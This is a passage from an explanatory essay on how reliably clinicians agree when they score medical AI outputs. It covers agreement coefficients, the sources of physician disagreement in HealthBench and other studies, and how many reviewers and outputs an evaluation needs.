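| Belgian letters, questions about content | 31 | 0.908 | 0.24 | Fleiss' kappa 0.22 |
| Belgian letters, overall score | 31 | 0.776 | 0.10 | None |

The last row suggests that the method would be much less reliable with a smaller panel. An average over 31 clinicians separates better summaries from worse ones fairly well, but on the same assumption, one clinician's overall score is almost no help in telling which of these summaries is better. A panel of three would reach a reliability of only about 0.25.

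Something similar happens with yes/no verdicts. Philipp and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.612 when they compared each physician with one colleague at a time, and 0.709 when they compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine. The physicians' judgments were the same in both comparisons, but a majority verdict is steadier than one colleague's opinion. A kappa measured against a consensus therefore shouldn't be compared with a kappa between two individuals.

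Which ICC to report depends on how the hospital will use the scores. The single-reviewer ICC applies if one doctor will check each summary, however many reviewers took part in the study, and the averaged ICC applies if a panel of five will always average its scores. The simplest policy is to report both, as the 2026 dental chatbot study *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* does for its three evaluators. Both coefficients measure how well the scores distinguish one output from another, not how precisely a panel estimates a model's average score.

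### How much the estimates can move

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample of outputs. In the example with three clinicians and four summaries, the 95% confidence interval around the ICC of 0.77 runs from about 0.18 to 0.98, so four summaries are too few to determine whether these clinicians are reliable.

A sample of 50 replies gives a better estimate of agreement between reviewers than a smaller one, but still leaves a lot of doubt. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed part of the user's last message from health conversations, had models reply, and asked whether each reply dealt appropriately with the missing information. Afrasyab, who is a physician, and two independent clinicians judged the same 50 replies.

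| Pair | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) | Gwet's AC1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrasyab and clinician O | 94% | 0.88 (0.71–1.00) | 0.88 (0.73–1.00) |
| Afrasyab and clinician G | 80% | 0.59 (0.37–0.79) | 0.62 (0.39–0.83) |
| Clinicians O and G | 74% | 0.47 (0.24–0.68) | 0.50 (0.25–0.74) |

The kappa was 0.59 with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79, so agreement could be fairly weak or strong. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so halving it would take about 200 replies instead of 50. The 50 replies came from only 33 prompts, and Afrasyab calculated the intervals by resampling prompts. Treating replies to the same prompt as unrelated could have made the results look more certain than they were.

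The prevalence problem can explain very little of the low kappa (0.47) between the two independent clinicians, although Afrasyab suggests it is part of the reason. AC1, which is less sensitive to prevalence, is only 0.50. Clinician O was stricter than clinician G, approving 52% of the replies while G approved 70%. These figures imply that G accepted 11 replies that O rejected, while O accepted only two that G rejected.

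Some published intervals are implausibly narrow. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* gives a 95% interval of 0.867 to 0.868 around its main ICC. For "Accurate", the researchers also report Cronbach's alpha, which equals their averaged ICC when the set of reviewers is fixed. Both are 0.791, but the interval for alpha is 0.724 to 0.845. The standard formula gives an interval that wide for about 115 summaries scored by all five reviewers.

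With the same number of summaries, the interval around 0.867 should run from about 0.82 to 0.90. Even if the nine criteria on each of the 200 summaries counted as 1,800 independent outputs, it would run from about 0.86 to 0.88. An interval as narrow as the published one would require well over 100,000 summaries, so the published range can't be measuring the uncertainty from having sampled these summaries and not others.

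The Belgian study has a milder version of the problem. Its ICC of 0.945 has an interval of 0.942 to 0.948, about what the formula gives if the 94 questions about each of the 30 letters count as 2,820 separate cases. But questions about the same letter are related, and a new set of letters could move the ICC outside this interval. For the overall score, which has only one question per letter, the interval is 0.649 to 0.875.

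### When agreement falls to zero

Reviewers can rate a model's outputs favourably and still show no agreement about which are better. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) asked three models 15 common questions about emergency care. Eight clinicians rated how much they agreed with favourable statements about the answers.

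| Quality | Favourable ratings | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 79% | −0.180 |
| Empathy and professionalism | 72% | −0.175 |
| Length and detail | 71% | 0.054 |
| Completeness | 65% | 0.021 |

Clarity has the highest approval, with 79% of ratings favourable, and the lowest ICC. Gerhardinger and colleagues describe the 79% as the "strongest agreement", which a reader could easily mistake for agreement between the reviewers.

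A negative ICC means that the average scores for the 15 questions differed less than random disagreement among the reviewers would produce. With eight reviewers who rate everything, a single-reviewer ICC cannot be as low as either of the two negative values, so they probably describe the panel's average. The Spearman–Brown formula converts −0.180 for the average to about −0.02 for one reviewer, which means the clinicians' ratings were close to unrelated rather than contradictory.

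Careful reviewers can still produce a low ICC, because it compares their disagreement with the differences between outputs. If the outputs are all about equally good, the ICC will be low. Koo and Li list a lack of variety, small samples and small panels among the causes of a low ICC, and recommend at least 30 varied cases and three reviewers. Gerhardinger and colleagues had 15 cases. They also asked for these ratings on all three models' answers to a question together, which would have blurred differences between good and bad answers. They suggest that reviewers understood words such as "empathy" differently, and they advise caution with the coefficients.

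The approval rates may still be a reasonable summary of what these eight people thought overall, but the ratings give no usable evidence about which of the 15 questions the models answered clearly or completely.

### Why reviewers can agree and be wrong

Agreement between reviewers limits how valid a score can be, but high agreement doesn't show that the score is valid. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the truth can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.43, one physician's "Accurate" score could have a correlation of at most 0.66 with the true accuracy of the summaries. Averaging the scores of five physicians raises this maximum to 0.89. The actual correlation could be anywhere below that, including zero if the reviewers all share the same misconception.

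Reviewers who rely on the same information can also make the same mistakes. Philipp and colleagues showed their physicians the reference answer from the original flashcard. This is a sensible way to save time, and it probably helped the physicians agree. But if a flashcard were out of date, several physicians might follow it and mark a correct answer wrong, which would increase agreement. Similarly, if a senior doctor teaches a panel to ignore missing drug doses, its members will agree more and miss the same errors.

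In Afrasyab's study, Afrasyab and clinician O agreed on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority verdict nearly always followed them, and clinician G was outvoted. Neither the majority vote nor the agreement figures show that G was wrong. Finding out would require evidence from outside the panel, such as a guideline or outcomes for patients who received similar advice.

### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

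Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. For kappa, most use Landis and Koch's scale, which *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire* sets out: up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". For ICCs, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 "poor", 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate", 0.75 to 0.9 "good", and above 0.9 "excellent". *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* uses Cicchetti's scale, which has lower thresholds: 0.40 to 0.59 is "fair", 0.60 to 0.74 "good", and 0.75 or higher "excellent".

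Here is what the three scales make of the PDSQI-9's "Accurate" criterion:

| | Koo and Li | Cicchetti | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (0.43) | Poor | Fair | Moderate |
| Average of five (0.79) | Good | Excellent | Substantial |

A paper could honestly use any of these six words for the same ratings. (Landis and Koch's scale is meant for kappa, but researchers use it for ICCs too. *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* calls its single-reviewer ICC of 0.73 "substantial" and the 0.91 for the average of its four reviewers "almost perfect".)

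The same ratings can also get a different label when a different coefficient is used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* argues against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's. The 30-day questionnaire study of tonsil surgery uses them for both. Deschepper calls the same median kappa of 0.36 "moderate" in one place and "low" in another, and on Landis and Koch's scale it is "fair".

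None of these boundaries comes from evidence about patients. Koo and Li say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability and present their own bands as a rule of thumb. They also advise choosing the label from the confidence interval instead of the estimate. By that method, the reliability of the averaged "Accurate" score is "moderate to good". How much agreement is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong score. A team choosing between two styles of summary might accept a reliability of 0.6. A hospital that lets one doctor's score decide whether a drug list goes straight into a patient's record should want much more, and should check separately how often its doctors agree on the dangerous errors.

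## Why clinicians disagree about the same output

An agreement coefficient measures how much reviewers disagree but doesn't identify the cause. One reviewer may be strict about everything, two may understand "complete" differently, or a tired reviewer may have missed a line. A clearer definition of "complete" would help with the difference in understanding but not with the missed line.

### Splitting the variation in scores

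Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963, and medical schools use it to check their exams. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, give the example of a practical exam with many possible examiners, medical cases and actors playing patients. A student's mark could depend on any of these, so the method estimates a separate variance for each instead of combining them into one error term.

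For a crossed design with one criterion, the theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + output effect + reviewer effect + remainder

The output effect is how far an output is above or below average quality. The reviewer effect is how lenient or strict a reviewer is across all the outputs. The remainder includes chance and a reviewer's reaction to a particular output. The variance of each part is called a variance component. If a study uses several criteria, the criteria get their own term, because some are easier to meet than others.

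The three clinicians who scored the four summaries in the earlier example were about equally strict. The second column below shows what happens if Reviewer C scores every summary one point lower.

| Source of variation | Original scores | Reviewer C one point stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reviewers | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Remainder | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Only the reviewer component changes. If C had instead marked down only the summaries that omitted a drug dose, much of that difference would have counted toward the remainder.

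### Strict reviewers and particular cases

Examiners in medical exams call strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, measured how much examiners differed in strictness in a British exam for physicians. Two examiners together watched each candidate with the same patient and marked independently, so any difference in their marks came from the examiners. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, differences in strictness accounted for 12% of the variation due to candidates, examiners and exam stations. Adjusting for them would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates.

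Examiners' strictness can account for a much larger share of the variation in scores. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 study of a communication skills exam in which strictness accounted for 44% of that variation and students' ability for only 10%.

Reviewers who are equally strict on average can still disagree about particular cases. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan. The same doctor, running late at the end of a clinic, might dismiss another patient's pain as a muscle strain. The paper calls lasting reactions to particular kinds of case, such as the doctor's habit with farmers, "stable pattern noise". It calls the effect of passing influences, such as fatigue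 or running late, "occasion noise", and differences in general strictness "level noise".

Occasion noise, the variation in one clinician's judgments of the same case at different times, can be considerable. One survey cited in a review asked surgeons about 19 test cases more than once. In 12 of the cases, surgeons reversed at least 20% of their answers. A study that collects each rating only once can't separate this noise from a reviewer's stable tendencies on particular cases, so both are counted as unexplained variation.

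The largest part of the variation in ratings often comes from reviewers differing on particular items, along with chance. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten faculty members estimated what percentage of borderline students would answer each of 120 exam questions correctly. The judges' average estimates ranged from 59% to 81%, but these differences in general strictness accounted for only 16% of the variation, and differences between questions for 18%. The remaining 65% came from judges differing on particular questions, along with chance.

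### What drove disagreement in HealthBench

The largest study of physician disagreement about medical language models' outputs is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). It uses data from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which physicians judged whether models' replies met given criteria. The study analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

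| Source of variation in the verdicts | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians differed little in general strictness, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points (a variance of 0.0043). A fairly lenient physician might pass 82% of cases and a fairly strict one 69%. That gap could still mislead a team with only two reviewers, but it explains little of the disagreement in HealthBench. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

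Medical specialty explained little either. Disagreement varied somewhat across 26 specialties, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant. Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on others. This was a weak test, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in whether replies passed but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model.

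Disagreement was most common for replies of middling quality. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half. Some of this is arithmetic, since two physicians chosen at random will disagree 50% of the time about a reply that half of all physicians would pass, but less than 10% of the time about one that 95% would pass. Borgohain and Mariathas also used the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement. When they left each case out of its own quality score, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

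Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate set of judgments, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
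| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Physicians disagreed much more when the user had left out relevant details, but no more than usual when medicine had no settled answer. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear, even if they would choose different treatments. When a user hasn't mentioned their age or current drugs, one physician may want the model to ask, while another may accept general advice.

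The comparison doesn't prove that the missing information caused the disagreement. Conversations that lacked information may also have been judged on harder criteria, such as whether the model sought enough context. Physicians disagreed on 30% of cases in the group of criteria about seeking context, more than in any other group. A better test would add the missing details to the same conversations and have physicians judge the new replies.

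*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a smaller cancer study, found a similar pattern. Two oncologists classified treatment recommendations for 50 invented lung cancer patients as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given. They disagreed mostly about whether there was enough information to decide and whether the treatment was the best choice for that patient. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so the study can't show how often oncologists would disagree in practice.

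### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments, made up of reactions to particular cases and passing influences. But their model has terms only for the physician and the criterion, not the individual case. Even if every physician agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the replies still goes into the remainder.

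If all physicians agreed on every case and 77% of replies met each criterion, the physician and criterion components would both be zero, and the remainder would be 100% even though no physicians disagreed.

The published figures are enough to separate real differences between cases from disagreement. The variance of a yes/no verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts that are "yes". The overall pass rate was 77%, so the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. (The 0.181 in the researchers' model is slightly higher because it is an estimate from a fitted model.)

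If a physician gives a case a positive verdict with probability p, two physicians chosen at random disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one physician's verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas put the average disagreement between pairs at 0.220, slightly below the 22.5% of cases with a split vote because it counts pairs of physicians rather than cases. The average variance within a case is half the pairwise figure, or 0.110. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.177 leaves 0.067 for differences between cases.

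| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 0.067 | 38% |
| Physicians' general strictness | 0.0043 | 2% |
| Remainder: other disagreement within cases | 0.106 | 60% |
| Total | 0.177 | 100% |

The 0.067 includes the criterion component of 0.0286. The other 0.038 or so comes from how well particular replies met their criteria. The original model included this variation in the remainder, so roughly a quarter of what looked like noise was real variation in quality.

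The remainder is still the largest component, close to the 65% that Kassab and colleagues found with a model that included a term for each question. Physicians' general strictness still matters little, accounting for only about 4% of the variance within cases. The 12% that McManus and colleagues found for medical exams is not directly comparable, because it leaves out the remainder. Calculated the same way, the HealthBench figure would be about 6%, although the two studies used different scales.

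The reliability of one physician's verdict is 0.067 ÷ 0.177, or about 0.38. Cohen's kappa is also 0.38, based on observed agreement of 78% and chance agreement of about 65%. When replies are compared on the same criterion, reliability falls to 0.038 ÷ (0.038 + 0.110), or about 0.26, because differences between easy and hard criteria no longer raise it.

About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so the averages are well supported, but a split vote on one case is almost no evidence of how a larger panel would have voted. The estimates assume that each case's graders were drawn at random from the physicians, but OpenAI did not assign them that way. If strict physicians tended to judge the same cases as other strict physicians, they would agree more often than a random pair, and some of the apparent difference between cases would be a difference between physicians.

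The remainder also includes both lasting differences of opinion and lapses, which can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer) only 53% of the time. They suggest that passing influences might explain 20% to 40% of their remainder, but HealthBench has no data to test this.

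### When reviewers hold different standards

Reviewers can disagree much more than they did in HealthBench. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings, they scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. The single-reviewer ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

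The ICC was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8 and Psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4.

Interviews after the scoring showed that the gap arose because reviewers A and C had each applied a consistent but different standard. C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

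The ICC for this quality was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings of the replies were nearly unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a steady gap between strict and lenient reviewers can make alpha negative by itself.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects competing clinical philosophies that better measurement can't resolve. They seem right about the underlying question of what an AI system owes a vulnerable user. But if a rubric stated whether a reply needs an explicit reminder, A and C would probably agree much more often. The people who wrote the rubric would have made the choice for them, so the team should report it as a policy decision.

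The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide, where a bad reply could do more harm, than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average deviation was 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 points for ADHD.

### What instructions can fix and what takes more ratings

Some of the disagreement in HealthBench looks avoidable. Physicians disagreed 19% of the time across the labelled cases. If missing context and ambiguous wording were the cause, removing their effect would lower the rate to about 13%, a reduction of nearly a third, even though the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

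Real users often leave things out of their questions. If the aim is to test how models handle this, the team should keep the gaps in the conversations rather than fill them. It can tell reviewers what a good reply should do about the gaps, such as ask about current drugs before suggesting a dose.

Clearer instructions should also help when reviewers interpret a criterion differently. Borgohain and Mariathas tried a version of their model in which each physician could be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. About half of the criterion component moved to this new term, which would make it roughly 8% of all variation, or more than three times the share for general strictness. (It would also mean that replies differ more in quality than the first model implied, raising the reliability for comparing them on one criterion from 0.26 to about 0.33.)

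Whether a team should try to resolve a disagreement between reviewers depends on the criterion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgment. Whether a note preserves an instruction to seek emergency care is a question of fact, so if two reviewers disagree, one has made a mistake that adjudication can correct. Clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about a judgment, such as whether a note is complete enough, and forcing them to agree discards that information.

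Instructions are unlikely to do much to reduce disagreement caused by fatigue, lapses or borderline replies. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't reliably use features such as the length of the reply or the wording of the criterion to predict which cases physicians would disagree on, so a team can't easily write instructions for those cases in advance. Averaging three reviewers' verdicts does help, reducing the variance within a case from 0.110 to about 0.037 if their errors are independent.

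Differences in reviewers' overall strictness average out only when a team adds more reviewers. Training with example scores may reduce disagreement, although the psychiatrists still disagreed widely after 90 minutes of it.

When reviewers hold different clinical views, a larger panel gives a more stable average, but that average depends on how many people with each view the team happens to recruit. For the disclaimers, the midpoint between A's and C's averages is about 3, a score that C almost never gave. Reporting the two averages separately would be more useful to a hospital, which could then decide which standard it wants its own system to meet.

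## How many reviewers and how many outputs

A team with a fixed number of clinician hours can spend them on more outputs, more reviewers, or extra scores for the same outputs. If it knows roughly how much scores vary between outputs and between reviewers, it can estimate how precise each plan's results would be. A larger panel in which each person scores fewer outputs often gives more precise results.

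### The variance of a mean score

In a crossed design where K reviewers score the same N outputs, the model's mean score contains the average of N output effects, K reviewer effects and N × K remainders. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so:

Variance of the mean score = V_output ÷ N + V_reviewer ÷ K + V_remainder ÷ (N × K)

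The standard error is the square root of this variance. (N counts outputs here, not readings as in the cost formula.)

Adding outputs shrinks the output and remainder terms but not the reviewer term, because a strict doctor stays strict however many summaries they review.

In the earlier example of three clinicians and four summaries, V_reviewer was zero, so the formula gives the same standard error as before, 0.55. With the stricter Reviewer C, the standard error rises to 0.73. Scoring 100 summaries instead of four would lower it only to 0.48, and scoring a million would lower it only to 0.47.

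### Three doctors and doctors in general

A team can leave the reviewer term out of the calculation if it treats its reviewers as fixed and limits its claim to them, as in "These three doctors would accept 77% of such answers." To claim that "doctors would accept 77% of such answers," the team has to treat its reviewers as random, meaning a sample of doctors, and keep the term in. The narrower claim may be enough for a clinic whose own three doctors will use the tool, but not for a paper that other hospitals will rely on.

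Researchers can easily claim that a result applies to reviewers in general while using a standard error that applies only to their own panel. For example, a t-test on the panel's average score for each output accounts for differences between outputs, but not for how other reviewers' scores might have differed.

Radiology researchers face the same problem when several doctors interpret the same scans. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, planned a comparison of two kinds of MRI scan for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta. They used variance estimates from a study of 114 patients and five radiologists to calculate how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference in diagnostic accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

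| What the result should apply to | Patients needed with five radiologists |
|---|---|
| Radiologists in general and patients in general | 213 |
| Radiologists in general, but only the patients in the study | 166 |
| Only these five radiologists, but patients in general | 126 |

Supporting the broadest claim would take 170 patients with six radiologists, or 134 with eight. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

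Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. If a team can't afford four, they advise treating the readers as fixed and stating that the result applies only to those readers. Ten Hove and colleagues discourage this, but it seems more practical for a study with three doctors, as long as the narrower claim appears in the abstract as well as the methods.

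### Five ways to spend 300 ratings

Suppose a team can afford 300 yes/no ratings like those in HealthBench. The variance components from Borgohain and Mariathas's figures were 0.067 for outputs, 0.0043 for reviewers and 0.106 for the remainder.

The formula still works if reviewers score different outputs. N is then the number of distinct outputs in the whole study, and the team divides V_remainder by the total number of ratings.

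| Plan | Output term | Reviewer term | Remainder term | Standard error | Hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, 300 outputs | 0.00022 | 0.00430 | 0.00035 | 0.070 | 58 |
| Three doctors, the same 100 outputs | 0.00067 | 0.00143 | 0.00035 | 0.050 | 66 |
| Three doctors, 100 different outputs each | 0.00022 | 0.00143 | 0.00035 | 0.045 | 66 |
| Ten doctors, 30 different outputs each | 0.00022 | 0.00043 | 0.00035 | 0.032 | 93 |
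| Thirty doctors, ten different outputs each | 0.00022 | 0.00014 | 0.00035 | 0.027 | 169 |

(The hours use the reading and training times from the earlier cost example.)

If the true pass rate is 77%, the result from one doctor would usually fall between 63% and 91%. If thirty doctors gave the same total number of ratings, the result would usually fall between 72% and 82%. Almost nine tenths of the variance in the one-doctor result comes from not knowing how strict that doctor is, so tripling the outputs to 900 would lower the standard error only from 0.070 to 0.067.

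The one-doctor study would also look much more precise than it is. One doctor's scores contain no information about how far that doctor differs from colleagues, so the usual calculation leaves out the reviewer term and gives a standard error of 0.024, about a third of the true figure.

The thirty-doctor plan takes 169 hours, about two thirds of which go to training. Even so, using the extra hours to add doctors reduces the standard error more than using them to add outputs. Three doctors could score about 870 different outputs between them in the same time, but their standard error would still be 0.040. Ten doctors would get a smaller standard error in 93 hours.

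When no two doctors score the same output, the team can't measure agreement, and it can't easily tell a strict doctor from one who happened to get poor outputs. Hillis and Schartz describe a compromise in which the team divides reviewers and cases into groups, and each reviewer scores every case in their group. Ten groups of three doctors, with ten outputs per group, would give a standard error of 0.034 and three ratings per output, which is enough to estimate agreement.

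These figures probably understate the standard error for small panels in a study with only one criterion. The reviewer component of 0.0043 covers only general strictness. Adding physicians' strictness on particular criteria, about 0.014, raises it to about 0.019 for a single criterion. With three doctors scoring the same 100 outputs, the standard error would then be about 0.084 instead of 0.050. With thirty doctors scoring ten outputs each, it would rise only from 0.027 to 0.033.

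### When the same reviewers score two models

Many teams want to compare two models rather than measure how good one is. If the same reviewers score both models' summaries of the same patient records, a reviewer who takes a point off everything lowers both means equally, without changing the difference between them. A difficult record that lowers both models' scores by the same amount doesn't change the difference either.

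Scoring more records does not cancel out reviewers' preferences between the models. Suppose one model writes short summaries and the other writes long ones. Doctor A finds the long ones tedious and scores them half a point lower on average, while Doctor B values the detail and scores them half a point higher. Scoring more records would measure these two preferences more precisely, but the average difference between the models would still depend on how many of the recruited doctors shared each preference.

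The variance formula also works for differences between models:

Variance of the difference = V_records ÷ N + V_preference ÷ K + V_rest ÷ (N × K)

V_records is how much the gap between the models varies from record to record, V_preference is how much it varies from reviewer to reviewer, and V_rest is the remaining variation.

Differences in reviewers' preferences can outweigh the differences between models. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own non-medical study, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. Sadab and Sakhawat found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models with the usual analysis, which treats the raters as fixed, but in none when they treated the raters as a sample of possible raters.

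The three raters agreed on which model was better in five of the 28 pairs. Leaving out each rater in turn changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first place to last. Much of the disagreement came from the raters' different preferences about length. They also differed on emojis. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by about a third of a point and another's by less than a tenth, and had no clear effect on the third's.

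Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of sentences would let three raters rank the models reliably, and that a test with 290 sentences would need 27 raters. Even 27 may be too few, because in their published figures raters disagreed about the models more than the models' averages differed, and the standard calculation then estimates the true variation between models as zero. If the models really are equally good, no panel can rank them reliably. Clinicians scoring accuracy against a patient's record should differ less than people judging emojis, but they may differ as much about whether a summary is "useful" or "concise".

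Having the same people score both models still helps. In the MRI example, Hillis and Schartz found that eight radiologists who read both kinds of scan could replace twenty who each read only one kind, with about the same number of patients. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found a similar advantage in machine translation. When the same translator scored every system's version of a document, repeated studies were much more likely to agree on which systems were better. For English to German, they were about twice as likely to agree as when translations were assigned without any grouping.

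### The smallest difference a study can detect

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study is likely to detect. "Likely" usually means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The minimum detectable difference is then about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

In a typical small study, three reviewers score two models' answers to the same 50 questions, which gives 50 outputs per model and 300 ratings in all. Using the HealthBench components here requires two further assumptions. The first is that half the variation between outputs comes from the difficulty of the question, which affects both models equally. The second is that reviewers' preferences between the models have a standard deviation of five percentage points, so many doctors would favour one model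 by a few points even if the models were equal on average.

| Three reviewers per model | 50 questions | 200 questions | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reviewers, no preferences between models | 15 points | 7 points | 0 points |
| Same reviewers, with preferences | 17 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| Different reviewers for each model, with preferences | 22 points | 19 points | 17 points |

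With preferences included, the typical study can reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points, such as pass rates of 77% and 60%. If one model passed 80% of the time and the other 70%, the study would probably find no significant difference, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the models were equally good. Giving the two models different reviewers makes the study even less sensitive, because differences in the reviewers' strictness no longer cancel out.

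Even these figures assume that the team knows how much reviewers' preferences vary. If it has to estimate this from its own panel, treating each reviewer's gap between the models as one data point, the multiplier for three reviewers rises from 2.8 to about 5.7, and the minimum detectable difference rises to more than 30 points. With ten reviewers, the multiplier rises only to a little over 3.

The same arithmetic applies to a hospital that wants to replace its model with a cheaper one and needs to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new model isn't worse by more than an acceptable margin. If the two models are equally good, Hillis and Schartz's method requires about as large a study to rule out a given deficit as to detect a difference of that size. Three reviewers and 50 questions could therefore rule out only a deficit of 17 points or more, a margin few hospitals would accept.

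Hillis and Schartz suggest starting from the smallest difference that would matter clinically, calculating which combinations of reviewers and cases could detect it, and checking whether the team can afford any of them. If it can't, the team has to accept a larger detectable difference or find more money. The advance calculation that McKinney and colleagues recommend covers the number of cases but not the number of reviewers, so a team following their advice could end up with several hundred cases and only two reviewers. A study large enough to compare average scores may still be far too small to find rare, dangerous errors.

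### How many ratings each output needs

The 300-rating example has so far left out the cost of producing outputs. For each output, someone has to find the patient record, remove names and dates, run the model and perhaps write a reference answer. When this work is expensive, it can make sense to get more than one rating of each output.

Suppose preparing an output costs as much as c ratings, and each output receives K ratings. An output then costs c + K in total, and a budget of B pays for B ÷ (c + K) outputs. Leaving out the reviewer term, which depends on how many people take part, the variance of the mean is:

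(V_output + V_remainder ÷ K) × (c + K) ÷ B

When K increases, the team can afford fewer outputs, but it measures each one more precisely. After multiplying out the brackets, only two parts depend on K: K × V_output, which grows as K increases, and c × V_remainder ÷ K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of ratings per output is:

K* = √((cost per output ÷ cost per rating) × (V_remainder ÷ V_output))

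If preparing a case costs as much as three ratings, the HealthBench components give K* = √(3 × 0.106 ÷ 0.067), or about 2.2. With a budget worth 600 ratings, the choices look like this:

| Ratings per output | Outputs the team can afford | Standard error, without the reviewer term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 46 | 0.041 |

One to five ratings per output give nearly the same precision, so a team doesn't need to know its costs exactly. Ten is clearly wasteful for this purpose. With these components, a second rating per output is worthwhile if preparing an output costs more than about 1.3 times as much as rating it once.

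K* rises when reviewers disagree more. With preparation still costing as much as three ratings, the PDSQI-9's single-reviewer reliabilities give a K* of 1.5 for the whole form and 2.0 for accuracy, on which reviewers agreed less.

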